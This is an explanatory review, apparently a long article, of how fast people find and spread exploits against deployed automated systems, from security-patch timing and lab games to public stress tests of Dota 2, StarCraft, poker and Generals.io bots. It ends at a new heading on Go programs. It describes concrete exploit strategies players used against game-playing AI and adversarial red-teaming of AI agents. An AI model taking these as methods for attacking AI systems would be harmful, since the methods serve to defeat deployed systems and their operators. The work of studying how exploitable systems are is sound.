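# How fast people learn to exploit deployed automated systems

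## What counts as an exploit, and how is the speed of finding one measured?

An automated system is a program that makes decisions without a person approving each one, such as a spam filter, a poker bot, a trading algorithm or a chatbot that answers customers. Once such a system is released, some people who deal with it look for inputs or behaviour that make it fail in their favour, and others often copy what works. Finding an exploit of this kind takes minutes in some cases and years in others. The difference matters to anyone deciding how much testing a system needs before release, and it bears on whether people could keep some control over AI systems more capable than themselves.

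Research on the subject is scattered across several fields. Computer security has records with dates going back a long time, and much of the vocabulary for measuring speed comes from that field. Game theorists separately defined what it means for a strategy to be exploitable.

### Exploits, skill, error and adaptation

An exploit is a repeatable way to make a system fail to one's advantage without being better than the system at its task. Suppose a camera shop's pricing bot checks a comparison site every hour and copies the lowest offer. A customer opens a seller's account on the site, lists a $400 camera for $40 with no intention of delivering it, waits an hour and buys the camera from the shop for $40. The next week, the customer does the same with a lens.

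A rival shop that undercuts the bot because it buys its stock more cheaply also costs the bot's owner money, but through ordinary competition. A seller who accidentally types 40 instead of 400 makes the bot fail just as the fake listing does, but this is user error. It becomes an exploit only when somebody notices the effect and starts producing it on purpose. A shopper who learns that prices tend to drop on Mondays and waits until then has adapted to the system without making it fail.

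The definition is imprecise in one respect, because whether a system has failed depends on what its owner wanted from it, and owners seldom write all of that down. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, faced the same problem and counted as a security breach any departure from requirements that the owner had stated or could reasonably expect, including some that the owner would recognise only afterwards. The CERT Coordination Center, which collects reports of computer intrusions, also uses a rule based on reasonable expectation. Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh (2000), in *Windows of Vulnerability*, concede that this rule is subjective, since one person may see a feature where another sees a flaw.

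### Exploitable strategies in game theory

Game theorists use the word more broadly, calling a strategy exploitable if an opponent who knew it could do better against it than against perfect play. Suppose a bot plays rock-paper-scissors for a dollar a round and chooses rock half the time, paper a quarter and scissors a quarter. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and ties the rest, for an average gain of 25 cents a round. No other reply earns more, so the bot's exploitability is 25 cents a round.

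A bot that chooses at random, playing each move a third of the time, has an exploitability of zero. Its strategy is one half of an equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither player can gain by switching alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's winnings are the other side's losses, every equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability. Let v be the average amount the opponent wins when both sides play the equilibrium. By definition, no other strategy wins the opponent more than v against the bot, so the bot loses at most v on average. No other strategy could guarantee the bot a smaller maximum loss, because the bot would then gain by switching to it, which an equilibrium rules out. Even an opponent who studies the bot for years or reads its source code can't average more than v without predicting its random choices.

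The guarantee holds only on average, so a lucky opponent can still win in the short run. It doesn't ensure that the bot wins much, either. A bot that plays rock, paper and scissors one-third of the time each only breaks even on average against a player who always chooses rock. The guarantee fails with three or more players, because two of them may combine against a third. It also covers only the game as formally specified, so a player could still beat a poker bot with flawless betting by finding a fault in the software that deals the cards.

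Most interactions with deployed systems are not zero-sum. Littlewood and colleagues note that an attacker's reward is not in general equal to the owner's loss, and the same is true of a spammer and a mail provider. The two meanings of "exploit" also do not always coincide. A strong chess player who beats a weak program by good play has profited from an exploitable strategy without using an exploit in the narrower sense. Always choosing paper against the rock-heavy bot counts under both meanings, since a small child could do it.

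### Stages and clocks

Exploitation goes through five stages. In the camera shop, the customer sees the price fall to $40 (discovery), repeats the trick with a lens to check that it works again (confirmation) and describes it on a forum, where strangers start using it (spread). The shop then makes the bot ignore sellers with no sales history (repair), and customers start looking for a way to give a fake seller a history (the search for the next exploit). Discovery time runs from first access to the first working exploit. Repair time runs from the moment the operator learns of the exploit to a fix that stops it.

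The stages can move at very different speeds within a single case. Arbaugh and colleagues traced a flaw in phf, a directory program that came with two popular web servers in the 1990s. Jennifer Myers found the flaw and disclosed it on 5 February 1996, and several organisations published corrections within weeks. The exploit spread widely only after June, when somebody released a script that let people with no skill use the flaw. Reported intrusions rose sharply in August, six months after the disclosure, and continued until November 1998 because many administrators had never installed the correction. The time of discovery is unknown, since somebody else may have found the flaw before Myers and kept quiet.

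The choice of clock matters as much as the choice of stage. The table compares two invented cases. In one, a company opens a game bot to the public and a player finds an exploit over the weekend. In the other, a payroll program runs undisturbed for three years until, one afternoon, an accountant tests whether it will pay the same overtime twice.

| Clock, up to the first exploit | Public game bot | Payroll program |
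|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 2 days | 3 years |
| Attempts | 600,000 games | 40 entries |
| Expert hours | 1,000 | 6 |
| People trying | 20,000 | 1 |

People exploited the game bot about 550 times faster than the payroll program in calendar time, but they needed 15,000 times as many attempts to do it. The payroll program is plainly the weaker of the two systems.

Littlewood and colleagues argued for this reason that calendar time is rarely the right variable for deliberate attacks. They proposed using effort instead, which includes the attacker's money, time, experience and ability, as well as time spent practising on other systems. An owner who wants to know how many months a system will last then needs to estimate separately how breaches depend on effort and how much effort people will put in over time.

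How quickly people find flaws depends on how many are looking as well as on their total effort. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public bug bounty programmes, in which organisations pay outsiders to report flaws. Any one researcher could expect to find only a limited number of bugs in a given programme. The total number found scaled as the number of researchers to the power 1.10, so twice as many researchers went with about 2.1 times as many bugs. Maillart and colleagues attribute this to the different skills and habits of mind that each newcomer brings. The rate of finds fell after launch roughly as time to the power −0.4, which puts the rate in the tenth week at about 40% of the rate in the first. Part of that decline came from researchers leaving for newer programmes, so a drop in reports is weak evidence that a system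 has become harder to break.

### The waiting-time formula

The simplest model of discovery treats every attempt as a draw from the same lottery. If each attempt succeeds with chance p, it fails with chance 1 − p, and the chance of no success in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. The average wait comes from adding up the chances that the search is still going before the first attempt, the second, the third and so on:

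1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1/p attempts.

At r attempts a day, that makes 1/(pr) days.

Suppose p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, is 1 in 2,000. A team that makes 500 attempts a day will wait four days on average, but the wait varies widely. Half of such searches succeed within about 1,390 attempts, while 37% are still going after 2,000 and 5% after 6,000. At the same p, a single tester who makes ten attempts a day waits 200 days on average, while ten thousand users who each make ten attempts a day wait about half an hour. A system may therefore be exploited on the afternoon of its release even if a careful tester could have tried for months without finding the exploit.

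The formula requires that attempts be independent, that p stay constant, and that the system be fixed, so its behaviour does not change between attempts. Engineers who study accidental breakdowns can often accept these conditions, but deliberate attackers learn from their failures. If a lock has 1,000 possible codes, someone who guesses at random and forgets each guess needs 1,000 tries on average. Someone who keeps a list needs about 500, and after 900 failures has a 1 in 100 chance on the next try. Littlewood and colleagues use a similar example with passwords and add that the attacker could sell the list, so one person's failures could shorten another's search.

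Learning of this kind makes success more likely as the search goes on, but people also try their most promising ideas first, which makes success less likely later. Littlewood and colleagues thought these two effects might roughly cancel, and left the question to experiment. Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, used data from intrusion experiments to divide an attack into a learning phase, a standard phase in which the attacker works through familiar methods, and an innovative phase in which the attacker has to invent new ones. Success is unlikely in the learning and innovative phases. In the standard phase, the times between breaches fitted the constant-chance model. If they are right, the formula describes the middle of a search reasonably well, but is little help in estimating how long a beginner needs to get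 that far or how long an expert needs once the familiar methods have run out.

The value of p also differs from system to system. Suppose that half of a batch of systems have a p of 1 in 100 and the other half 1 in 10,000. The average wait over the batch is 5,050 attempts, yet half of the systems are exploited within about 340. Real data are similarly skewed. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) reports that Householder and colleagues studied flaws with published, working attack code and found a median time to publication of 2 days and a mean of 91. Giving only one of these figures can make attackers look either very fast or rather slow.

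Searchers also differ in how long they keep finding flaws. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models the discovery of software flaws by several kinds of tester. In the model, one automated method, which alters inputs blindly, stops finding flaws after a few months, while more inventive methods still find new ones after ten years. Once a searcher stops finding flaws, p is effectively zero and any further attempts are wasted. Littlewood and colleagues likewise allow for a chance that no amount of effort will ever produce a breach. The formula doesn't allow for this, since (1 − p)^n always shrinks towards zero as n grows.

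### Gaps in the record

The record of real cases from which p and r could be estimated is lopsided, because failures make news and a bot that has gone five years without being exploited seldom does. Usually nobody has counted the attempts against such a bot, either. Reporting of failures is also patchy. Arbaugh and colleagues warn that their data include only the intrusions that victims chose to report, and that reports dwindle as people get bored with an old flaw.

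A long period without an exploit may also mean that nobody was trying. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) discusses Adam Chlipala's argument that most software was safe because experts had limited time and spent it on code whose flaws would sell for a good price. In terms of the formula, 1/(pr) was large because r was tiny. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010) is consistent with this argument. In its data, which cover up to a decade of popular operating systems and applications, the rate at which people found flaws depended much more on circumstances outside the software than on its quality.

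Secret exploits distort the record in the other direction, making discovery look slower than it was. Someone who profits from an exploit has good reason to keep it secret. According to Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's summary, Bilge and Dumitraş searched data from 11 million computers and identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. The attacks had lasted between 19 days and 30 months, and 312 days on average. These figures cover only exploits that eventually became known, since those that stayed secret have no recorded date.

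Then there is the start of the clock. Three figures from 2026 all purport to give the time that attackers take to exploit a software flaw:

- Minus seven days, on average, for 2025. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, reports this estimate from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Mandiant counts from the release of the patch, so a negative number means that attackers usually got there before the fix did. The same measure stood at 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.
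- Three days, on average. The security firm Rapid7 counts from public disclosure, and tracked 43 serious flaws that attackers had newly exploited in one quarter, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*.
- 298 days, at the median. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy also count from disclosure, but to the first dated evidence of exploitation in public records, and they include flaws many years old.

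The last figure is the slowest partly because of what its dates record. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy traced 3,756 dates of first exploitation to their origins and found that 2,401 were the day a catalogue listed the flaw. Only 875 came from a sensor that had detected an attack. In an earlier run, 40% of the dates recorded when attack code was published rather than when it was used. After they reclassified those entries, the number of flaws apparently exploited before disclosure fell from 458 to 86.

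None of the three figures measures discovery time, because none starts from the attacker's first access. For game bots, filters and chatbots, the release date is often the best substitute for the date of first access, but it is a rough one if outsiders had a trial version earlier or the operator has changed the system since release.

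## How fast do people learn to beat algorithms in laboratory experiments?

People in laboratory experiments often learn to beat a simple program within a few dozen rounds, or roughly ten minutes. If winning depends on a more complicated pattern, most people still haven't spotted it after 300 rounds. These experiments avoid the worst gaps in the public record because the experimenters know how the program works and when each person first played against it, and they keep the results of people who never found a way to beat it.

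March (2019), in *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 90 experiments in which people played economic games with or against programs. People often behaved differently when a program replaced a human opponent, generally becoming more selfish and more rational. They often learned to exploit the program, even when it responded to their choices and they knew little about it beforehand. In two experiments with simulated markets, however, sophisticated trading programs made more money than people did.

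Only a minority of the 90 experiments are relevant to how people discover ways to beat an algorithm, because about half used programs that followed an equilibrium strategy, and in most, participants received a detailed description of how the program would behave.

### Opponents that favour one move

The easiest case to analyse is an opponent who picks between two moves at random but picks one of them too often. *Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence* (Shachat and Swarthout, 2008) summarises several older experiments of this kind. In one, published by Fox in 1972, people played 200 rounds against a program that chose one move 60% of the time. They made the best reply slightly more than half the time at first, and this slowly rose to about 75%. In Lieberman's 1962 experiment, the opponent played an equilibrium strategy for 100 rounds and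 then switched without warning to an exploitable one. Best replies rose from about 20% just after the switch to about 70% a hundred rounds later. Lieberman's result is harder to interpret, because equilibrium play would also have led people towards the same move.

A player needs about 100 rounds to reliably tell a move that the opponent makes 60% of the time from an even split. Over n rounds, the observed share of a roughly even choice typically differs from its true value by about 0.5/√n. That is 5 percentage points when n is 100, so a 60% share is two such distances from even. A 55% lean takes 400 rounds to stand out as clearly, and exploiting it gains the player less. In an earlier experiment, Shachat and Swarthout varied the size of the lean. People began to move towards the best reply only when the program strayed by more than 15 percent from its equilibrium share of two-thirds.

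### Programs that respond to the player

When a program reacts to its opponent, the opponent may instead be able to steer it. In *Rage Against the Machines*, Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2008) tested this with 681 people, most of whom played over the internet. A person and a program ran rival firms for 40 rounds, and each chose how many units to make. The price fell as their combined output rose. A firm that made x units while its rival made y earned x(108 − x − y), as long as the price stayed above zero. In equilibrium, each firm makes 36 units and earns 1,296. The participants knew that the program used a fixed algorithm, but not which of five it was.

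| Program | How it chose its output | How people did against it |
|---|---|---|
| Best response | Most profitable reply to the person's last output | Ahead almost at once |
| Fictitious play | Most profitable reply to the person's whole record | Ahead, but gradually |
| Trial and error | Moved in steps of 4, turning back when profit fell | Ahead |
| Reinforcement | At random, favouring outputs that had paid well | Ahead on average, with very uneven results |
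| Imitation | Copied whichever firm had just earned more | Behind |

A person can steer the best-response program, for example, by holding output constant. If the person makes x units every round, the program makes (108 − x)/2 and the person earns x(108 − x)/2 a round. That profit is highest at x = 54, where the person earns 1,458 a round and the program, making 27 units, earns 729. Staying at 54 means giving up a short-term gain. Cutting output to 40 would earn the person 1,640 for one round, but the program would then increase its output to 34.

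Economists call this strategic teaching, and Dürsch and colleagues found a lot of it. They simulated a player who could foresee the program's every move but ignored how its own moves affected later rounds. People who came back for another session earned more than this simulated player against three of the five programs, which they could only have done by influencing what the program did next. One person, who left the comments "tried to trick him" and "tricked him", settled into a cycle of 108, 70, 54 and 42 units. The first step floods the market and loses 108, but it drives the program out for a round, and the next three steps earn 2,660, 1,890 and 1,638. The cycle averages 1,520 a round, compared with 1,522 for the best possible cycle.

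How long people needed to learn to beat a program seems to have depended on how many past rounds it used. The best-response program responded only to the previous round, so anyone could exploit it immediately, whereas fictitious play averaged over the whole game, so exploiting it took patience. According to Shachat and Swarthout, Messick found something similar in 1967, when people won more from a version of fictitious play that used five past rounds than from one that used them all.

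Some of the instant lead over the best-response program was probably luck, though. Dürsch and colleagues counted the players who made at least 50 units in at least 36 of the 40 rounds, which meant starting by the fifth round, before they could have learned much. Among first-time players, 19% did this against the best-response program, where this is profitable, but 15% also did it against the imitation program, where it isn't. In repeat sessions the figures were 32% and 11%. It looks as if some people start out aggressive against any opponent, and much of the learning shows up only when they return. However, internet players could choose which program to face again, so the repeat figures may partly reflect who chose which program. Even against the programs they beat, first-time players earned slightly less on average than the equilibrium profit.

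People could not beat the imitation program because both firms sell at the same price. Whenever that price is above cost, the firm that makes more units earns more, and the program copies it. People therefore could not pressure the program into making less, and those who tried drove down the price and both sides' profits. Fictitious play, which people did exploit, earned the most of the five programs, so an owner who cared about money would have preferred it to imitation.

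### Patterns too complicated to find

In *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents*, Brockbank and Vul (2021) assigned 194 students to play 300 rounds each against one of eight bots. Each bot tracked one kind of regularity in the student's moves, predicted the next move and played whatever would beat it. Students had to break their own habits to avoid losing, and had to work out the bot's predictions to win.

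The two simplest bots kept only three counts. One counted how often the student repeated a move, stepped up to the move that beats it, or stepped down to the move that loses to it. Suppose a student has mostly repeated moves. After rock, the bot predicts rock again and plays paper, so the student can step down to scissors and win. Stepping down keeps winning until the downward steps outnumber the repeats. Most students finished ahead of these bots, 17 of 21 against one and 22 of 26 against the other.

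Three more bots kept nine counts, for example by tallying the student's next step separately after rock, after paper and after scissors. Students roughly broke even with two of these and beat the third. The last three bots kept 27 counts, enough to track what a student does after every possible pair of moves, and these bots won consistently. Keeping 27 counts is easy for a computer, yet only 8 of 46 students finished level or ahead after 300 rounds against the two strongest bots. Brockbank and Vul leave open whether people fail to keep track of such patterns or fail to work out how to respond to them.

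People run into much the same limit when the bot doesn't adapt to them. In a later paper, *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior* (2024), Brockbank and Vul added bots that followed fixed patterns. *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (2025), which uses the same data, reports that people quickly caught on when the bot's next move depended only on the previous move. They did modestly better than chance when it depended on who had won the last round, and no better than chance when it depended on both. Most people can therefore fail to exploit a fixed system for a whole session, even though its weakness never changes.

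### Fixed, random and adaptive defences

A more practical comparison comes from Gutierrez, Černý and colleagues, in *Evaluating Models of Human Adversarial Behavior Against Defense Algorithms*. They recruited 304 people online to play cyber attackers for 50 rounds, which took about ten minutes. In each round the attacker chose one of five computers or passed. Each computer carried a label with the points to be won or lost, and the defending program had secretly turned some of them into decoys. Each person faced one of three defences:

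- The first used the same two decoys every time. People found the safe targets very early and averaged 612 points out of a possible 750.
- The second drew its decoys at random from fixed probabilities. People averaged 248 points, although always attacking the best target would have earned about 447.
- The third learned from where it had caught the attacker before. People averaged 173 points.

The adaptive defence did best, but it took at least 20 rounds to do clearly better than the random one. Most of the fall in the attackers' scores came with the switch from fixed decoys to random ones, which a system can make without adapting. Scores fell partly because there was less to win, but people also collected a smaller share of what was available, 55% against random decoys compared with 82% against fixed ones.

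Together with the duopoly results, this suggests that adapting protects a program only if people can't predict how it will adapt. The best-response program adapted every round, yet people exploited it sooner than they exploited any program that adapted more slowly.

### Willingness to exploit a machine

People who know how to exploit a program may still not do it if they would feel bad about it. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments on whether people treat an AI partner as considerately as a human one. In one game, the first player can either end the game with 30 points each or trust the second player, who then either shares (70 points each) or takes 100 and leaves the first player nothing. Among second players, 75% shared when a human had trusted them, compared with 34% when an AI had. Beforehand, 83% had expected the AI to cooperate, about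 the same as for a human.

Karpus and colleagues also tested whether people enjoy beating machines, using a game in which betraying a cooperative partner puts a player ahead of the partner but earns the player fewer points than cooperating. In this game, 80% cooperated with the AI and 86% with a human, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants therefore seem to have been motivated by points rather than by beating the AI. They reported guilt over exploiting people but none over exploiting AI.

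Most of these games lasted a single round, so they measure people's willingness to exploit programs, not how fast they learn to do it. Other experiments had similar results. In March's review, people who could pay into a shared pot gave about half as much when the other members were programs as when they were human. Dürsch and colleagues found that people in a duopoly with a program produced 33% more than the equilibrium output, while people in a similar experiment between humans produced about 9% less. In the waiting-time formula, feeling no guilt about exploiting a program raises r but doesn't change p.

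### From the laboratory to the public

These results are not reliable forecasts for deployed systems. The stakes were small: the online attackers could earn at most $4.25, the rock-paper-scissors players got course credit, and most of the duopoly players competed only for a place on a high-score table. Payment also changed how people played. Duopoly players paid by results made 42 units on average, while those on the internet made nearly 49. The games were also unusually easy to learn from, with a handful of rules and a score after every round. A spammer or a trader may wait much longer for feedback and may not be able to tell what caused it.

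The experiments probably also make people look slower than the public would be, because sessions were short and participants worked alone. March describes bidding-contest experiments in which people sometimes learned more from watching another player than from playing, and in which advice helped them learn. The player who found the four-step cycle had no way to share it. If that player had posted it on a forum, everyone facing the best-response program could have used it the same evening.

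For that reason, the average score, which most of these experiments report, is a poor guide to how long a public system will last. Even if four people in five fail to work out a pattern, a large group of users is likely to include someone who does.

The experiments also measure only what happens inside the game. At least one internet player in the duopoly study hacked the experimenters' system and tried to change the scores to reach the top of the high-score table.

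## How quickly did players find the weaknesses of strong video-game and poker bots?

OpenAI's two best-known game bots could defeat leading professionals, but players found ways to beat both within days of first playing them. The first win against one of them took about six hours. Libratus, a poker program from the same period, stayed ahead of four specialists through a 20-day match, repairing itself every night. These matches resemble a public release more than laboratory experiments do, because the players were often highly skilled and could compare notes. However, none of the bots played people for long, and good players sometimes win without using an exploit.

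### OpenAI's one-on-one Dota 2 bot

In the video game Dota 2, two teams, usually of five players each, try to destroy each other's base. Each player controls one character. In August 2017 OpenAI took a bot for the one-on-one version to The International, a major Dota 2 championship. The bot had learned mainly by playing against copies of itself. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), it won 26 of 27 games against six current or former professionals between Monday and Friday, not counting games they played against older versions of the bot.

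OpenAI also set up the bot at a public event there, where people played over 1,000 games and tried to beat it by any means possible. Their successful exploits were of three kinds:

- Each base sends out small computer-controlled soldiers that march towards the enemy. A player could get the bot's soldiers to give chase just as they appeared. After several rounds of this, dozens of soldiers were following the player around the map instead of fighting, and the bot's defensive tower eventually fell.
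- By buying two particular items at the start, a player could move much faster than the bot and get a quick first kill. The player then had to use this head start to kill the bot once more.
- Some players killed the bot in the opening minutes by landing three to five of their hero's ranged attacks in quick succession.

The last of these barely counts as an exploit, because it took a lot of skill. Still, the players who did it were rated 6,000 to 7,000, and the bot had beaten a professional rated 10,000 by ten games to nil. OpenAI published the list nine days after the first professionals played the bot, so the public found all three within nine days. OpenAI did not say how many of the 1,000 games people won, or when they first won.

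A professional known as Pajkatt found a weakness more quickly, winning one game out of three on the Monday after buying a magic wand unusually early. The wand gains charges when an opponent uses abilities nearby, and its owner can use them to recover health. During training, the bot's copies had chosen their purchases from a few dozen approved sets, none of which included an early wand. The bot was generally very good at judging who would win a fight, but Pajkatt lured it into one that it misjudged.

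OpenAI added the early wand to the list and continued training. By Thursday the bot had started using its attacks from where the opponent couldn't see them, which stops a wand from charging. OpenAI's engineers hadn't known about this rule until a professional pointed it out. The fix therefore took at most about three days, and it seems to have worked, although OpenAI doesn't mention anyone trying the wand again.

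But it fixed only one weakness. OpenAI thought it could fix the three exploits the public had found in much the same way, but thought the full five-on-five game would need a bot that could handle situations it had never seen.

### OpenAI Five Arena

OpenAI Five, OpenAI's bot for the full game of Dota 2, lost two games to top players at the 2018 championship. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) attributes one of these losses to high-level strategic play, which is skill rather than an exploit. After much more training, the bot beat the reigning world champions 2–0 on 13 April 2019.

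OpenAI (2019) opened its Dota 2 bot to the public for 78 hours, in an experiment called Arena, to find out how exploitable it was. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games and won 42 of them. People abandoned 3,140 of the games they lost, some before play had begun. They won about 1% of the 4,117 games that both sides played to the end.

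The first human win came in game 459, six hours and nine minutes after the launch, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. That was a long wait. People won one game in 173 overall, so p, the chance of winning a game, was 42/7,257, or about 0.0058. If p had been the same in every game, as the waiting-time formula assumes, the chance of no win in the first 458 games would have been

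(1 − 0.0058)^458 ≈ 0.07, or 7%.

This may mean that players got better at beating the bot as the weekend went on, but there are other explanations. The formula treats the wins as independent, although a few teams won several times each. Player.One reported 22 winning teams at the time, while Berner and colleagues later counted 29. Counting each winning team only once raises the chance of such a slow start to 25% with 22 teams, or 16% with 29.

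Stronger teams may also have arrived later. Arena opened in the small hours of Friday in Europe. ONE Esports reported that the first winners were Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand. It was afternoon there by the time they won. They could have won because they were better than the earlier teams, without learning anything from them.

Players may also have faced more than one version of the bot, because OpenAI's training run ended on 22 April, the day after Arena closed. If the bot was improving, a constant win rate would suggest that players were learning.

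Winning teams also seem to have played more. They won 24% of their games, according to GamesBeat. If that figure pools all their games, they played about 175 in total, or six to eight per team, compared with an average of 2.3 for all teams. Practice may have helped them win, but they may also have won because they had more chances, or kept playing because they had won.

The best evidence that one team found a repeatable exploit is that it won ten games in a row. If its chance of winning each game had been 1 in 173, the chance of ten straight wins would have been about 4 in 10^23. Even a team that won 24% of its games would win ten in a row less than once in a million attempts.

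According to ONE Esports, the players avoided group fights, which the bot relied on heavily, and attacked along separate routes. They killed the bot's soldiers before they reached the team's base, because buildings are much harder to destroy without soldiers nearby. They also used invisibility to attack buildings and escape, which the bot handled badly. They bought items that do extra damage to buildings, and once the bot's main building was exposed, they destroyed it before the bot reacted.

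This approach doesn't seem to have spread far, even though players discussed the bot's weaknesses on Reddit and Discord all weekend. GamesBeat counted only a handful of teams with two or more wins in a row. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, said nobody had found the easy-to-execute exploits that affect hand-programmed bots. The average rating of the 115 people on winning teams was 6,500, so beating the bot probably took good players even when they knew what to do. A player could read about the strategy in a few minutes but would still need four capable teammates. Arena closed too soon for anyone to learn whether more teams would have mastered the strategy with another week of practice.

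### AlphaStar's loss to MaNa

In December 2018, DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each at the strategy game StarCraft II. MaNa won a live broadcast rematch on 24 January 2019. He did not face the same opponent throughout, so the result doesn't show that he needed six games to find a weakness.

According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the December versions could see all the visible parts of the map at once. The January opponent was a prototype that had to move a camera around the map, as people do, and had trained for only seven days. Korzekwa's *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (2019) reports that the two professionals faced 11 different versions in 11 games. MaNa could therefore learn only about habits that several versions shared.

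*AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019) credits MaNa's win to careful scouting and an army well suited to beating the one type of unit AlphaStar had massed. Korzekwa adds that MaNa exploited AlphaStar's blatant failure to manage its units, and considers three possible explanations for the loss: the camera, the short training, and a flaw AlphaStar had all along.

Korzekwa leans towards the first two. Versions with about as little training as the prototype had lost 94% of their games to the ones that beat MaNa in December, and the prototype seemed worse at handling events in different parts of the map. But DeepMind's internal ratings put this camera version almost level with the others. Those ratings came from games between programs, so they might not have reflected a weakness that no program had learned to attack. When AlphaStar later played on the public ladder,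 people posted games in which it trapped itself in its own base or kept using failing tactics. Those games make a long-standing flaw more plausible, but they don't show that the December versions had the flaw MaNa exploited.

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) at DeepMind trained some programs solely to find weaknesses in the main ones, which then learned to defend against them. The final version ranked above 99.8% of rated players, but it played under anonymous accounts, so opponents had little chance to study it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games "do not directly measure its susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play".

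### Libratus and nightly repair

The poker program Libratus came closest to repairing its weaknesses as fast as people could look for them. In January 2017, it played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialised in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Brown and Sandholm (2017), who built Libratus, describe the match in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*. Libratus beat all four professionals, winning by an average of 0.147 big blinds a hand, or about 17,600 big blinds over the match. A big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that open each hand.

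An earlier program, Claudico, had lost to four professionals by more than 0.09 big blinds a hand. According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), that result was on the edge of statistical significance even after 80,000 hands. Poker results are so noisy that a player who found a real weakness could need thousands of hands to confirm it.

The game has about 10^161 decision points, far too many to solve in full, so before the match Libratus computed an approximate equilibrium strategy for a simplified version with fewer bet sizes. If an opponent bet $101 early in a hand, Libratus might treat the bet as $100. This rounding does little harm when the sizes are close, but a good response to $150 may be very different from a good response to either $100 or $200. A professional could look for bets that were far from any size in the simplified version.

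One way Libratus dealt with the problem was to stop rounding bets later in a hand, when fewer possibilities remained, and work out a response to the exact bet. In a version of poker small enough to analyse fully, Brown and Sandholm found that exact responses reduced the program's exploitability from 1.465 big blinds a hand to 0.119.

Libratus repaired its strategy for the first betting round every night. During the day, it recorded which bet sizes its opponents used most and how far these were from the sizes its strategy already covered. It then picked three and computed responses to them overnight. By morning, any response that was accurate enough became part of its strategy. A player who had found a profitable gap would want to use it often, but doing so made Libratus more likely to close it.

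Unlike the easily steered best-response program in the duopoly experiments, Libratus mostly used its opponents' bets only to decide which part of the game to work on, then computed a strategy for that part meant to hold up against anyone. Its repairs therefore didn't open new gaps, as adapting to an opponent's habits can. Libratus also varied its bet sizes at random by up to 8%, so opponents had to keep adjusting.

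The professionals lost even though they could review every hand the bot had held. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Noam Brown recalls giving them a log of these hands each day. In ordinary poker, a player sees perhaps a third of an opponent's hands.

It is harder to say whether Libratus repaired weaknesses faster than the professionals found them. Together they played about 6,000 hands a day, and Libratus could make fewer than 60 repairs over the whole match. If they had found weaknesses faster, they should have been able to profit from the ones that remained, and the final score gives no sign that they did. But the score would look much the same if Libratus had few weaknesses to find. Libratus chose what to repair by how often opponents used a bet, not by whether the bet was making them money, so a repair isn't proof that anyone had found a real weakness.

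The professionals also never played a version without nightly repair, so nobody knows how much the repair contributed. Computing exact responses later in the hand may have mattered more. Against the previous leading poker program, the precomputed strategy alone lost by a small margin that could have been chance, while the version that computed responses during play won clearly.

OpenAI's one-on-one bot was harder to fix than Libratus. Libratus could compute a response to an attack without human help because the form of the attack was known in advance. It would be a new bet size, which is just a number. OpenAI's engineers had to notice that the magic wand was the problem and change the training to include it. They repaired that weakness quickly, but the public found others at the same championship.

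### Longer contests since 2025

The bots of 2017 to 2019 are outdated as measures of what AI can do, and few newer ones have repeatedly played people who knew they were facing a bot. *VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which people clearly adapted. Its bot for competitive Pokémon battles, playing with the one team it had trained on, won some games against a player who had qualified for the world championships. The bot was very strong at first, but strong players could learn to beat it after enough games in a row. Angliss and colleagues don't say how many games that took. A second program, trained to beat each of their best bots, ended up winning almost every game, so the weaknesses were large.

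Obscuro, one of two stronger programs that have held up better, plays a form of chess in which each side sees only part of the board. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) reports that it beat the top human player 16–4 and lost only three of 100 games against players of varying skill. But a 20-game match gives an opponent little time to test an idea and then exploit it.

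*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes the longest test. Generals.io is an online strategy game in which players capture territory on a partly hidden map. "Superhuman" here means stronger than the best people in ordinary play, but not necessarily in the program's worst cases. The same version of the program played on the public ladder for two months, from April to June 2026, and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. Because the program didn't change, anything people learned about it remained true throughout the test.

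Players showed no clear sign of learning to beat the program. It finished first in all ten weekly rankings, leading by 2.7 points in the first week and by between 16 and 21 in each of the last three. These rankings are only indirect evidence, because they also depend on which people were playing and how many games each had played. The program's most frequent opponent, whom the community regards as the best player of all time, won 67 of their 256 games, a few of which were played after the two months.

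That is about one win in four, many times the public's success rate against OpenAI Five. Yet one team beat OpenAI Five ten times in a row, while the Generals.io player may have won through skill alone. A bot's overall win rate is therefore a poor guide to how exploitable it is. Knowing whether this player won a larger share of games with practice would be more useful, and Straka and colleagues have released the replays needed to check.

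## How did amateurs come to beat superhuman Go programs?

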